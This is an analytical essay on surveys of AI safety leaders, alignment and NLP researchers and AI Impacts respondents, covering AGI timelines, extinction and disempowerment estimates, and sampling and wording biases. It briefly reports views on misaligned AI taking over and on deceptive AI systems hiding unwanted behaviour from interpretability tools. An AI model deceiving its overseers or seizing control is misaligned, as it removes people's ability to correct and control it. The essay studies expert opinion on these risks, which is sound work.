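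Something like this may have happened in the parallel survey. Effective altruists rated work on AI and other existential risks at 3.84 on average on a five-point scale, and guessed that others would rate it at 4.43. A commenter from Rethink Priorities, which runs much larger surveys of the movement, found the actual ratings surprising, because in its data the people most involved in the movement gave AI risk and biosecurity the highest priority. AE Studio accepted that the guesses matched the older survey better than its own respondents' views did, but pointed out that it had asked how "promising" each cause was, not how much money it should get. The exchange didn't settle the matter, but respondents may have understood their movement's views better than the survey results suggested.

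No larger survey exists to check the alignment results in the same way. If people at the leading companies expected AGI sooner than newcomers did, and few people from those companies answered, then the field as a whole was closer to what respondents guessed than the survey suggests. AE Studio reports that its main results held when it excluded various groups of respondents. This is some reassurance that the results don't depend on those groups, but it can't show how people who didn't take the survey would have answered.

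The sponsor also had an interest in some of the results. AE Studio wanted to pursue neglected approaches to alignment, and the first finding it listed was that researchers don't think current work is on track, which it took as support for such approaches. *The case for a negative alignment tax* opens with the finding that most respondents see no conflict between safety and capabilities, then argues that making AI safer need not make it less capable. The company was open about its views, published its data, and warned readers not to conclude from the ranking that everyone should abandon theory. Its interest could well have affected which questions it asked and which results it emphasised, but it is harder to see how that interest could have made researchers misjudge each other.

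### The older survey of language researchers

The idea of asking specialists to predict one another's views came from philosophy. AI Impacts' *Metasurvey* mentions an earlier project in which philosophers misidentified their colleagues' most popular view on 4 of 30 questions. AI Impacts invited people to predict the answers of about 1,600 authors from two machine learning conferences.

*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2023) applied the same idea to researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the field that language models came out of. The survey ran in May and June 2022, a few months before ChatGPT's release. It had 480 respondents, and the results cover the 327 who had co-authored at least two papers at the field's main venues in the previous three years, about 5% of the 6,323 people who qualified.

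This survey was more precise than AE Studio's in two ways. Respondents knew exactly which group they were predicting, and for each statement they chose one of five ranges, such as 20–40%, to estimate what percentage of that group would agree.

| Statement | Agreed | Average prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling up existing methods will be enough to solve practically any important problem in NLP | 17% | 47% |
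| The field should draw more on neighbouring sciences, such as linguistics | 82% | 53% |
| The field focuses too much on performance on benchmarks (standard tests) | 88% | 65% |
| Solving some important problems will require explicit representations of linguistic structure | 50% | 38% |
| Understanding AGI should be a significant priority for NLP researchers | 58% | 56% |
| AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century as bad as all-out nuclear war | 36% | 37% |

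Some of these gaps come from cautious guessing. Across all 32 statements, actual agreement ranged from 17% to 89%, while average predictions ranged only from 35% to 73%. When most people agreed with a statement, the average prediction was never higher than the actual agreement. Michael and colleagues mention this tendency to guess near the middle as a possible reason the field was less divided than its members thought.

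It can't be the whole explanation, because respondents also got the order wrong. They thought belief in scaling was more common than belief in linguistic structure, when it was only about a third as common. Michael and colleagues suggest that public discussion of ever larger models had given a false picture of the field. Of their respondents, 58% followed discussion of NLP on Twitter but seldom posted, and 18% posted about it regularly.

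The researchers' accurate prediction about catastrophe may be partly luck. More than a third of them thought that an AI catastrophe on the scale of nuclear war was plausible, and on average they predicted that about the same share of their colleagues would agree. But their average prediction was between 35% and 38% for about a quarter of the statements, including several about technical research on which actual agreement was quite different.

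People who were more confident in their predictions were not more accurate either. In a longer version of the paper, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) reported that people who were "completely confident" were off by 20.9 points on average, compared with 18.5 for those who were "slightly confident". No other two confidence levels differed by more than chance would explain.

This sample had its own biases. Of the respondents, 58% lived in the United States and only 8% in Asia or the Pacific, compared with 35% and 26% of members of the field's professional association. Academics made up 73% of the sample, and respondents may have been predicting the views of a field with more people from industry. On one question, they guessed that 61% would agree that private firms have too much influence, and 77% did. Agreement was 82% among academics and 58% in industry. The guess would have been right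 only if about seven in eight researchers worked in industry, so most of the gap must have some other cause.

In 2024, nobody could do the same calculation for AE Studio's survey, because nobody had data on the views of researchers at large companies or a count of how many there were.

### What has changed since 2024

The five years in AE Studio's question run to early 2029. AI has advanced very fast since the 2024 survey, so its answers are a poor guide to what researchers expect now. AI safety leaders gave newer estimates in the February 2026 survey. If the field has moved towards earlier dates, someone who was wrong in 2024 about what colleagues expected could be right today without having changed their mind.

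Nobody seems to have repeated the paired questions with safety researchers. For a 2025 paper, Field asked 111 AI experts about their own beliefs and which arguments persuaded them, but not about what they thought other experts believed.

The closest thing in 2026 was a set of polls by Compassion Aligned Machine Learning (CaML), a group that wants AI systems to care about all sentient beings. CaML put 14 statements to a panel of 14 researchers, including Berg, and then collected 1,444 public votes on those statements and one more. In the public poll, 84% agreed that deceptive AI systems would be able to hide unwanted behaviour from interpretability tools, while the panel was fairly evenly split.

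That difference could mean that specialists and the wider community disagree, but it could also reflect the panel's unusual makeup. A commenter counted about five of the 14 members as working mainly on animal welfare or possible AI sentience, and CaML agreed that it should have made the panel's focus clearer.

Brazilek, Tidmarsh and Woodward (2026) ran the polls in *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies* because people they had talked to had "very different intuitions about where the alignment community stands". They asked voters only for their own views, so the polls can't show whose intuitions were wrong.

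## The 2026 survey of AI safety leaders

In February 2026, guests of the Summit on Existential Security filled in a survey before the event. It asked how likely they thought human extinction or permanent disempowerment was, when they expected AGI, and which work should get more resources. The organisers published the answers of the 59 guests who gave permission. Claude Opus 4.6, a language model, wrote most of the report, and the organisers then checked its claims by hand.

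The organisers described these people as leaders and key thinkers in existential risk and AI safety, which isn't quite the same group as AI safety researchers. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which runs the Summit, announced the 2023 event as one for people who work on existential risk "directly or indirectly", including grantmakers. A committee of eight advisers chose some of the guests, and about 25 other people recommended less well-known colleagues. CEA said it wasn't trying to gather the people who do the most valuable work, and it expected about 160 guests that year. If the 2026 Summit was the same size, the published results include a little over a third of its guests.

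| | Median | Mean | Middle half of answers | Full range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | 25% | 34% | 14–50% | 5–95% |
| Year by which AGI has a 50% chance | 2033 | 2034 | 2031–2036 | 2027–2045 |
| Year by which AGI has a 25% chance (48 answers) | 2030 | 2030 | 2028–2031 | 2026–2040 |

### What people meant by disempowerment

The most common answers to the question about extinction or disempowerment were between 20% and 29%, with a second cluster at 50% and above. Nine people (15%) said 70% or more. The lowest answer was 5%, which was also AI researchers' median answer to a somewhat different question in 2023.

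One difference is that the Summit question didn't mention AI. It asked for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100, from any cause. Most respondents were presumably thinking of AI, but one wrote that most of their estimate came from the wider effects of technological progress, such as nuclear war after civilisation collapses. So the 25% is an upper limit on the median estimate of the risk from AI, and quoting it as a p(doom) for AI overstates that estimate by an unknown amount.

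Respondents had more trouble with the term "disempowerment." One wouldn't apply it to a future in which humans as we know them are gone, as long as considered human preferences still have a major influence on what happens. Another excluded futures in which humanity deliberately hands power to a successor species that shares many of its values. A third put the chance of extinction below 10% and thought there was a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, but added that such a future need not be bad. One asked how much control most of us have over what we do with our time even today.

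The same beliefs can produce very different numbers under these two readings. Someone might think there is an 8% chance of extinction, a 12% chance that AI takes control and ignores human values, and a 30% chance that AI ends up in charge but looks after what people care about. That person would answer 20% on the narrow reading, which falls in the main cluster, and 50% on the broad one, which falls in the worried cluster. Some of the disagreement among the 59 respondents is therefore probably about what a word means, but nobody asked them to split their answers into parts, so we can't say how much.

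### When they expected AGI

The survey defined AGI as AI that can fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy, better and more cheaply than human workers. The automation only had to be feasible, even if employers hadn't adopted it. The definition includes physical jobs such as barbers and builders, and several respondents said this made their dates later because they expected robots to be the bottleneck. One would have given a date one to three years earlier for computer jobs alone.

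Thirteen people (22%) thought there was at least a 50% chance of AGI by 2030, and 73% thought the same of 2035. Two years earlier, AE Studio had found that most alignment researchers didn't expect AGI within five years. Most people at the Summit still didn't expect it by 2030, at least on this demanding definition. AI has improved a great deal since February, so some of them would presumably give earlier dates now.

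Leaders who expected AGI sooner tended to think the risk was higher, but the link was weak (a correlation of −0.25). Expected dates account for only about 6% of the variation in the risk estimates.

Readers of the results argued about whether the dates were suspiciously close together. One pointed out that in January the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had published far wider ranges for superintelligence. The 10th and 90th percentiles given by Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its forecasters, were 2027 and 2195. Another reader replied that Kokotajlo's range shows how unsure one person is, while the survey's range shows how much many people's middle guesses differ. Everyone in a group could have 2033 as their middle guess and still be very unsure about it.

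### More effort on human takeovers

Respondents then rated whether the community should put more or fewer resources into various risks, from −2 ("much less") to +2 ("much more"). Support was clearest for work on the risk of people using AI to seize power, for instance to set up a permanent authoritarian state. Of the 59 respondents, 43 (73%) wanted more or much more effort on this, and the mean score was +0.78. Work on "better futures", which aims to make the long-term future good rather than just avoid disaster, scored +0.51. Takeover by misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals nobody intended, scored −0.14.

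The last figure, −0.14, surprised the organisers, but it is very small. Across 59 people it adds up to about −8 points, the same as if eight people had said "less" and everyone else "the same". The average also combines opposing views, since people who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards more work on misaligned AI and those who expected it later leaned substantially towards less. Saying that AI safety leaders want to move away from misaligned AI would therefore be a poor summary.

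In a separate question, 58 people chose up to three areas, from a list of 14, that they thought most needed significantly more resources. Advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy, and relations between China and the United States ranked highest. Technical safety research ranked tenth, chosen by 15%. If everyone had chosen three areas and the choices had been spread evenly across the list, each area would have been chosen by 21%.

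The results are compatible with a group that worries most about misaligned AI, because neither question was about which danger is greatest. Someone could think misaligned AI is by far the biggest threat and still say it already gets enough attention. Technical work accounted for more than half of the people in the 2025 headcount of the field, and one respondent wrote that they had answered mainly by what seemed most neglected.

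Seven months before the September warnings, nearly three quarters of these leaders wanted more work on a danger in which the AI does what its owners tell it to. The survey results are not compatible with a group that worries only about AI that disobeys its owners, though a reader who knew the field only from reports on those warnings, such as Chivers's, might well have had that impression.

Some respondents explained their reasons in comments. One thought politicians and the public might find human takeover easier to grasp. Another expected national security agencies to deal with AI-assisted bioterrorism themselves, and wanted the field to focus on authoritarian states because that danger was more likely to come from those same agencies. Concerns were already broad in the 2020 survey, where the median respondent attributed only about half of the risk to AI with the wrong goals.

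Guests also wrote memos for the event, and the organisers found broad agreement in them that power grabs and entrenched dictatorship could matter as much as alignment. Guests disagreed about how well aligned current models are. Some thought developers had largely dealt with the worrying behaviour seen in recent models, while others thought current models are misaligned in ways that would be catastrophic if the models were more capable. They also disagreed about having AI do the alignment research, which some considered a real strategy and others considered building superintelligence and hoping it goes well.

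### The dispute over the sample

One commenter thought the survey had recorded an echo chamber. He said the organisers invited people partly because they shared an outlook, which he associated with effective altruism and with two office buildings, Constellation in Berkeley and Trajan House in Oxford. The organisers then recommended memos by prominent members of that circle, several of which called for more attention to human takeover, before polling the guests and reporting the results as the beliefs of "leaders and key thinkers". He guessed that the invited circle accounts for about 30% of the thinking on existential risk and AI safety.

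The organiser who replied accepted the point about outlook as fair for an event on existential risk. A second critic said this missed the objection, because several groups say they care about existential risk and don't belong to that circle. He named five:

- the people around MIRI
- the campaigners for a pause
- academic machine learning researchers
- researchers who treat safety as a problem of many interacting agents and institutions
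- the people around Anthropic, who are more positive about racing to build AI.

Someone who had attended answered that about two and a half of the five were decently represented.

The organiser gave more reasons to doubt that the memos had influenced the answers. The team had highlighted some memos at first but soon ranked them by guests' votes, and those about the dangers of aligned AI did well. He had started the survey because he kept hearing disagreements about resources, so he expected that many guests had made up their minds long before. He also thought many had probably answered before reading the memos, although he didn't have the full data.

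The organisers could settle whether the memos influenced the answers by comparing people who answered before the memos went up with people who answered afterwards. The memos would have to have changed the minds of at least 14 of the 43 people in favour of more work on human takeover for support to have been below half without them. That seems like a lot, though it isn't impossible, since respected colleagues wrote the memos. The votes don't help settle the question, because the voters were the same guests.

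The survey answers ranged from 5% to 95%, which counts against the idea that the guests all thought alike about risk. But people can disagree about the odds and still share assumptions about what deserves attention, and the first critic was mostly complaining about those priorities.

No analysis of these 59 answers can replace the people who weren't there. Take the critic's 30% at face value, and suppose that the Summit's mean of 34% holds for that part of the field. If the other 70% of the field had a mean of 10%, the overall mean would be

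0.3 × 34% + 0.7 × 10% ≈ 17%

and if the others had a mean of 60%, it would be 52%. The direction isn't obvious, since more people from MIRI would have raised the result and more academics would probably have lowered it. For the share who want more work on human takeover, the possible range is even wider, from 22% if nobody else agreed to 92% if everybody did.

The second critic was bothered more by the averaging of answers than by the invitations. He argued that each group has only a few real thought leaders, and that any gathering this large mixes them with people who lead much less. He would judge an event's diversity by whether it invited each group's strongest critics of the consensus, and he expected the Summit to do moderately well on that. If the organisers know who the respondents are, they could examine the averaging by splitting the answers by seniority. This would be worth doing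 because Samuel Marks claimed in September that concern at AI companies rises with rank.

The wording of the question on resources also drew a complaint. Some respondents may have read it as asking what should grow, and others as asking how to divide a fixed budget. Only the second reading requires them to balance every "more" with a "less". The individual answers would show which respondents did this, but the published averages combine everyone's answers. If many respondents assumed a fixed budget, the slightly negative average for misaligned AI may mean only that they had to take resources from another area to give more to work on human takeover.

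Another commenter observed that people who think AGI is far away are less likely to make a career in AI safety, and that those who worry about present harms often call themselves AI ethicists and would be unlikely to attend such an event. This is true, and it is a good reason not to use the survey to predict when AGI will arrive. It is a much weaker objection to using the survey to learn what AI safety leaders believe, because that doesn't depend on why they joined the field.

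The organisers themselves acknowledged another bias: people who let them publish their answers may differ from those who didn't. They could check this too, by comparing the median with and without the withheld answers.

### Seventeen interviews from 2023 and 2024

An older project, *Big Picture AI Safety* (McLean, 2024), covers some of the same disagreements in more depth. Euan McLean of FAR.AI, a safety research nonprofit, interviewed 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024. He sought people with varied opinions and backgrounds, favoured senior ones, and was limited to those he could easily reach. He approached people at MIRI, but none was available.

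The interviews date from the time of GPT-4, so their comments on technology are now mostly outdated. They are still useful as a record of how much senior people disagreed.

| Subject | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned AI taking over is a believable route to catastrophe | 7 | 2 |
| The first human-level AI will be much like today's language models | 7 | 4 |
| Progress will become extremely fast once AI can do AI research | 4 | 1 |
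| Regulation could help prevent catastrophe | 7 | 2 |
| AI development should slow down in some way | 3 | 1 |
| The movement should campaign for a pause | 1 | 3 |
| Reverse-engineering neural networks is a top research direction | 6 | 2 |
| Some voices push views that are too extreme or weird | 4 | 1 |

The numbers are minimums, because McLean didn't raise every subject with everyone. The first row means at least two and at most ten of the 17 rejected the takeover story. McLean concluded the field was more divided on important questions than an outsider might think, which seems fair even with counts this rough.

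Alex Turner, one of the two who rejected the story, argued that language models had turned out to be good at understanding what people mean. He thought that if an AI did take over, it would be because a human had told it to. Two years later, the Summit's guests wanted more work on a similar danger. Nora Belrose put the chance of an AI takeover at around 1% and was more worried about extreme inequality becoming permanent, which she put at around 5%. Gillian Hadfield feared that AI systems that don't follow social and legal rules would destroy the trust that banks and courts depend on.

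Daniel Filan described a future in which AI runs the economy and humans live on in something like a wildlife preserve ("We get Australia"). Humans would be permanently disempowered but not extinct, and the Summit's respondents would have disagreed about whether to count this outcome.

Three of the four interviewees who discussed campaigning for a pause thought it was a bad idea, whereas AE Studio found majority support for a pause or a dramatic slowdown. Part of the difference may be that a person can want a slowdown but dislike campaigning for one. The interviewees were also more senior, and in AE Studio's data, people who had published alignment papers were less supportive of a pause or slowdown. But four people are far too few to support strong conclusions.

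Six interviewees thought the movement communicated badly. Four of them complained that some people in it put others off with extreme or weird views. According to McLean, they objected that Eliezer Yudkowsky was too confident of disaster and that the campaign group PauseAI risked alienating people with its protests. Evan Hubinger criticised Conjecture, an AI company in London, for opposing sensible policies because they didn't go far enough. David Krueger disagreed with the complaint. He thought people were too afraid of sentences like "AI might take over", which get attention and explain the worry clearly.

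This is only weak evidence that the field's most outspoken figures are more extreme than its members overall, because nobody from MIRI was there to answer and the complaint was partly about tone. Hubinger himself joined the extinction warnings of September 2026, so an expert who finds other people's messaging too extreme can still be very worried.

Four interviewees also said that many people in AI safety defer to a few leaders, such as Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, instead of thinking for themselves. If so, these leaders' views would be common in the field. This seems to conflict with the complaint about extreme voices, although both could be true if different people defer to different leaders.

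One reader of the interviews suspected that the list of mistakes came from two groups complaining about each other. Half of the list seemed to come from people who wanted the movement to be less theoretical, less insular and less extreme, and to stop asking for a pause. The other half seemed to come from people who wanted it to be more independent, further from the AI companies and more interested in policy.

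## The AI Impacts surveys of thousands of AI researchers

AI Impacts writes to everyone it can find who has recently published at leading AI venues, unlike the Summit's organisers and Euan McLean. People often compare the 5% median from its Expert Survey on Progress in AI with the safety leaders' 25%. They also quote the 5% figure as the view of AI safety researchers, though these made up at most about a tenth of respondents.

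The newest published results are from October 2023. Katja Grace, who leads the project, ran the survey again in 2024, but the results don't seem to have come out. AlexChalk (2025) asked for newer surveys in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, and Grace replied in July 2025 that hers "should be out soon". In October, AI Impacts was still promising the results.

| Round | Venues | Even chance of high-level machine intelligence by | Median probability of an extremely bad outcome | Median probability of extinction or similar disempowerment |
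|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2 | 2061 | 5% | Not asked |
| 2022 | 2 | 2060 | 5% | 5% |
| 2023 | 6 | 2047 | 5% | 5% |

High-level machine intelligence, the survey's version of AGI, exists once unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, whether or not anyone uses them for it. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports that almost all the questions stayed the same from round to round, so the answers are comparable over time. Between 2022 and 2023, the expected date for high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years earlier, but the median risk estimate did not change.

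Opinion on the pace of AI progress may have shifted since 2023. That year, 35% of respondents said slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic for humanity's future, 38% said faster, and 27% said the current speed. In the survey that Sandle reported in November 2026, more than half of AI researchers wanted to slow or stop frontier development. The two questions differ, since someone could want to hold back the most advanced systems without slowing all of AI, but the gap is large enough that the 2023 figures look dated.

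### How the 2023 survey worked

Grace and colleagues collected the names of about 21,800 people who had published in 2022 at five large conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) or in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. They found email addresses for 20,066 of them, but 1,607 of the addresses didn't work. Of the remaining 18,459 people, 2,778 (15%) responded to the survey.

The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so that people who worried about AI would have no special reason to accept. In a pilot, the team offered each person in one group $50, to keep or give to charity, and offered another group nothing. The first group responded much more often, so the team offered everyone the $50. It also sent four or five reminders.

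Most questions went to a random subset of respondents, which kept the survey to about 15 minutes. Each respondent got one of three versions of a question about extinction, and together the versions received 2,637 answers, from 95% of participants. Some readers saw that only 655 people had answered one version and wrongly concluded that the rest had skipped the question. Because the versions were assigned at random, any large difference between the answers should come from the wording.

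### What the wording did to the answers

| What the question asked about | Answers | Median | Mean | Width of the middle half of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 19 points |
| The same, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 19.9 points |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems causing the same outcome | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 29 points |
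| An extremely bad long-run outcome, such as human extinction, assuming high-level machine intelligence is built | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | Not reported |

The answers to the third question, about loss of control, are inconsistent with the answers to the first. If humans fail to control AI and die out as a result, then AI advances have caused human extinction. The third question covers only part of the risk in the first, so its answers should be the same or lower. Instead, its mean was 3.2 points higher and its median was double. With groups of this size, chance alone would produce such a gap in the means less than 1% of the time, and the 2022 round had the same pattern (20.5% against 15.7%).

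One likely reason is that naming a cause makes the outcome easier to picture. People can judge a detailed story more probable than a vaguer one that includes it, an error called the conjunction fallacy. Some respondents may also have read the question as "if humans can't control AI, how likely is extinction?", a reading that would justify a higher number.

The hundred-year limit lowered the mean by only 1.8 points, which could easily be chance. Respondents were probably thinking about the coming decades whichever version they saw, though the two means, taken literally, imply that nearly nine tenths of the risk for all time falls within the next century. The small difference suggests that the missing end date in the 2023 question explains very little of the gap between AI researchers and the Summit's guests (5% and 25%).

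For the last question in the table, respondents divided 100% among five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad. They had to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist, which should have raised the answers of anyone who doubts that it will. But the mean for "extremely bad" was only 9%. Respondents with a vague worry could put it under "on balance bad", while the other three questions asked only about the worst case.

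This also makes it hard to say whether AI researchers became more or less worried in the year after ChatGPT's release. On the five-outcome question, the mean probability given to extremely bad outcomes fell from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023, and the share of respondents who gave them at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%. But on the plain extinction question, the mean rose slightly, from 15.7% to 16.2%.

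Forecasts of dates depended even more on wording. Respondents asked when machines could do every task gave a combined forecast of a 50% chance by 2047. For those asked when machines could do every occupation, the combined forecast didn't reach 50% until 2116. The two dates ought to be close, since occupations consist of tasks. Grace and colleagues don't know why they are 69 years apart, but the second group had first thought about particular jobs, such as surgeon and lorry driver, which may have made full automation seem further off.

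The extinction estimates might have been far lower if the question had been asked in a different format. In an experiment by Ezra Karger and colleagues, college graduates gave answers almost a million times lower when they saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X". AI Impacts replies that a researcher whose real guess was one in a million would have typed 0% or 1%, and that it is hard to see why they would have typed 5%. It adds that if the 5% came from carelessness, respondents who had thought a lot about the subject should have given lower numbers than the rest, but they gave somewhat higher ones. Both replies are reasonable, but testing the other format on AI researchers would provide better evidence.

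Grace concedes that nobody knows how much of the 5% is extinction and how much is disempowerment. Some respondents wrote comments about outcomes other than extinction, and in her experience AI researchers often worry more about those. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 experts and forecasters about extinction alone. Shendruk (2026) reports in *Stop trusting the extinction math* that specialists in existential risk gave the highest median of any group, a 4.75% chance of extinction from AI by 2100. Those specialists are closer to the AI safety field than most of AI Impacts' respondents, but their median is far below the Summit's 25%. A good part of the Summit's figure may therefore be disempowerment too, although different people answered, more than three years apart.

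### Why the mean is three times the median

The published figures are enough to work out roughly how the answers to the plain extinction question are distributed. Half of the respondents said 5% or less. Together they contribute at most 2.5 points to the mean of 16.2%, and if they all said zero, they contribute nothing. The rest has to come from the other half, so that half's average answer lies between

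(16.2 − 2.5) ÷ 0.5 ≈ 27% and 16.2 ÷ 0.5 ≈ 32%

Among the half of AI researchers who gave lower estimates, the typical researcher thinks the risk is small or negligible. The average estimate from the other half would be unremarkable among AI safety leaders.

Everyone in the top quarter of respondents must have answered at least 19%, because the middle half of the answers spans 19 points and no answer can be below zero. On the loss-of-control wording, the top quarter answered at least 29%, which is higher than the Summit's median. The two populations therefore overlap a good deal, even though their medians are far apart. They overlap less on the five-outcome question, where only about one person in ten gave a probability of 25% or more to an extremely bad outcome.

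About 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of this group still gave at least a 5% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. Nearly two thirds of all respondents gave some probability to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes.

Seventy per cent of respondents wanted society to give safety research higher priority, and 54% called the alignment problem very important or among the most important in the field. But respondents generally didn't think it was more valuable to work on today than other problems in AI, which is probably where they differ most from people who have made alignment their career.

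Grace and colleagues asked 671 respondents to what extent people's concerns about future risks from AI come from misunderstanding AI research. Of these, 55% answered "to a large extent" or "almost entirely", and only 16% said "not much" or "hardly at all". Someone can believe this and still put the risk of extinction at 10%, if they think the public worries about the wrong things. But a researcher who hears colleagues complain that the public is confused could easily conclude that those colleagues see no danger.

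### Dietterich's refusal and the funders

In 2023, AI Impacts invited Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, to take its survey, but he declined after reading the questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he objected that many of them came from "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". For example, some required respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence will be built, which not every AI researcher accepts. He thought almost any answer to such a question could support an alarming conclusion.

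He is right about the assumption, but it can't explain the figures reported in the news. The three questions about extinction or disempowerment don't include it, and their mean answers were 14% to 19%. The question with the assumption had the lowest mean of the four.

Dietterich objects more broadly that the survey asks how much to worry instead of analysing how harm would happen. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher in Amsterdam, took part and later regretted it because the questions didn't name a mechanism. The loss-of-control wording comes closest to naming one, and it got the highest answers. A full account of how AI might kill everyone could well have got lower answers, since it would have given sceptics particular steps to reject.

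Grace answered that it matters whether most AI researchers consider extinction a concern, and that at least one survey should find out. The survey also asks about more familiar dangers. About half of the respondents rated eleven of these before they saw any mention of extinction, and 86% of that half thought that false information, such as deepfakes, deserved substantial or extreme concern. AI Impacts picked that half at random, so comparing its extinction estimates with the other half's would show whether the order of the questions made people more alarmed. The design can't show whether respondents would have brought up extinction by themselves, because that requires an open question.

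On balance, the framing objection is stronger against the exact numbers than against the survey's main finding. Respondents who thought the idea was nonsense could answer 0%, yet more than half of all respondents answered 5% or more.

Critics also objected to the survey's funding. Open Philanthropy paid for the 2023 survey, and AI Impacts has had grants from other backers of effective altruism. Grace replied that this kind of work finds funding easily, so she has little reason to please anyone. Much of the money also went to respondents, and she argued that it would be strange to spend $100,000 on reducing bias in who answers and then add bias for the funders' sake.

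That is a good defence against the charge of distorting the results, but funders also affect which surveys exist. Open Philanthropy cares about extinction, and a foundation that cared mainly about discrimination or jobs would have paid for different questions. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, made the related point that the sampling frame leaves out the main conferences on AI and ethics. Adding them might have lowered the extinction estimates, because AI ethics researchers tend to be more sceptical of that risk.

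### The 85% who didn't answer

A 15% response rate is fairly normal for a survey this size. AI Impacts cites an analysis of 199 online surveys in which the median rate was 26%, and surveys sent to more than 20,000 people typically got about 10%. A 2025 survey of AI researchers by O'Donovan and colleagues got 4%. Whether the people who didn't respond think differently matters more than the rate itself. In the worst case, so many missing answers could move the median almost anywhere.

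Some people decline to take part because of their opinions, as Dietterich did. In 2024 AI Impacts gave people a link to explain why they didn't want to participate. Only 12 replied, and two of them said they wanted to prevent what they thought such research would lead to. Others are just busy. Mitchell ignored her invitation because she doesn't answer strangers who ask her to do more work, and she suspected that the survey therefore attracts junior people. Grace and colleagues found that neither time in the field nor number of citations significantly affected when respondents expected high-level machine intelligence. This is some reassurance about the forecast dates, but not about the other answers.

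Of the people who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end of the survey, and on average 96% of those who saw an ordinary question answered it. If talk of extinction drove sceptics away, some of them should have quit when they reached those questions, but few people quit after starting. About 15% of the people who looked at the survey left without answering anything, but they could see only the first three pages, and extinction first came up on the third.

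AI Impacts also looked up details of many people who hadn't responded and compared them with those who had. It found two differences that could matter:

- Women responded at about two thirds of the average rate, and they expected less extreme outcomes in both directions. But they made up only about a tenth of the people invited. If their mean estimate were 10 points below men's, giving them their proper share would lower the overall mean by about a third of a point.
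- People who had studied for their first degree in Asia responded at 84% of the average rate. Their median for extinction or disempowerment was 10%, compared with 5% for those who had studied in Europe or North America, so the survey may slightly understate the risk that researchers see.

This comparison is more than any of the surveys of safety researchers has done. But it can only correct for traits that the surveyors can look up, which don't include nonrespondents' views on extinction.

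To check whether worried researchers were more likely to respond, AI Impacts looks at the respondents who had thought least about the subject. It reasons that someone who has barely considered smarter-than-human machines is unlikely to spend 15 minutes on a survey because of strong feelings about them. These respondents also had a median of 5%, compared with 9% among those who had thought about the subject "a lot" or "a great deal". This is the best evidence that worried researchers didn't produce the 5% median by responding in large numbers.

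The mean is easier to distort, so it is worth checking how much AI safety researchers could have added to it. Suppose that a tenth of the respondents belonged to the field and answered like the Summit's guests, with a mean of 34%. The other nine tenths would then have a mean of

(16.2% − 0.1 × 34%) ÷ 0.9 ≈ 14%

which is only about two points lower than the published figure.

According to an appendix to the 2023 paper, 71% of the people who had thought most about the subject put the chance of an extremely bad outcome above 10%. The same appendix gives their median estimate as 5%, which means at least half of them answered 5% or less, so at most half could have answered above 10%. At least one of the two figures must be wrong, so the 71% figure is best left unquoted.

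### Are AI researchers any good at forecasting?

Shendruk calls estimates like these "a hunch with a percent sign", because nobody has data on how often AI causes extinctions. She thinks that averaging many hunches produces another hunch, and she quotes Grace and colleagues' warning that their respondents don't seem to be accurate forecasters. Their paper explains that respondents disagree so widely that most of them must be far from the truth, and that small changes in the wording of questions change their answers a lot.

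Skill at forecasting might not have helped much. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* points out that AI became good enough to win the International Mathematical Olympiad more than a decade earlier than forecasters had predicted in 2021. Grace defends the surveys by arguing that every policy on AI relies on someone's guess about the future, and that the guesses of thousands of informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of decision-makers. She also thinks the exact numbers deserve little trust.

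For finding out what researchers believe, the wording effects are a bigger problem than the researchers' accuracy, since a survey can measure a mistaken belief. The effects suggest that many respondents have no settled number in mind, only a sense that catastrophe is unlikely but possible, which they report as 5% on one form and 10% on another. A difference of a few points between two groups or two years may therefore not reflect any difference in belief. The gap between 5% and 25% is harder to attribute to wording, because the median for AI researchers was no higher than 10% under any of the four wordings.

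### Nearly the same question at a Harvard book event

On 11 March 2026, about 180 people came to a public event at Harvard to hear Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, talk about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, interviewed him and raised counterarguments. Soares and Kestin also ran the survey and wrote the paper about it, so Soares helped measure his own effect on the audience.

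Of the people who came, 89 answered the same questions before and after. Their median answer about extinction or disempowerment rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. The median among AI researchers in 2023 was 5%.

The wording explains some of the gap. Kestin and Soares asked people to assume that AI companies would carry on "largely unimpeded by external intervention", which rules out futures in which governments step in. People also had to choose from seven ranges, one below 5% and five above 20%, which may have made high answers look normal. The list in the 2020 survey of safety researchers may have done the same for low answers.

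Another question on the form allows a fairer comparison because it used the exact wording of the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement that extinction risk from AI should be a global priority, as did two other surveys. Before the talk, 93% of the 89 audience members agreed with the statement, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. Since the wording was the same, the differences must come from who answered and when. Two years of AI progress could explain part of the 53-point gap between the undergraduates and the audience, but most of it is probably because the audience chose to attend a talk about a book with that title.

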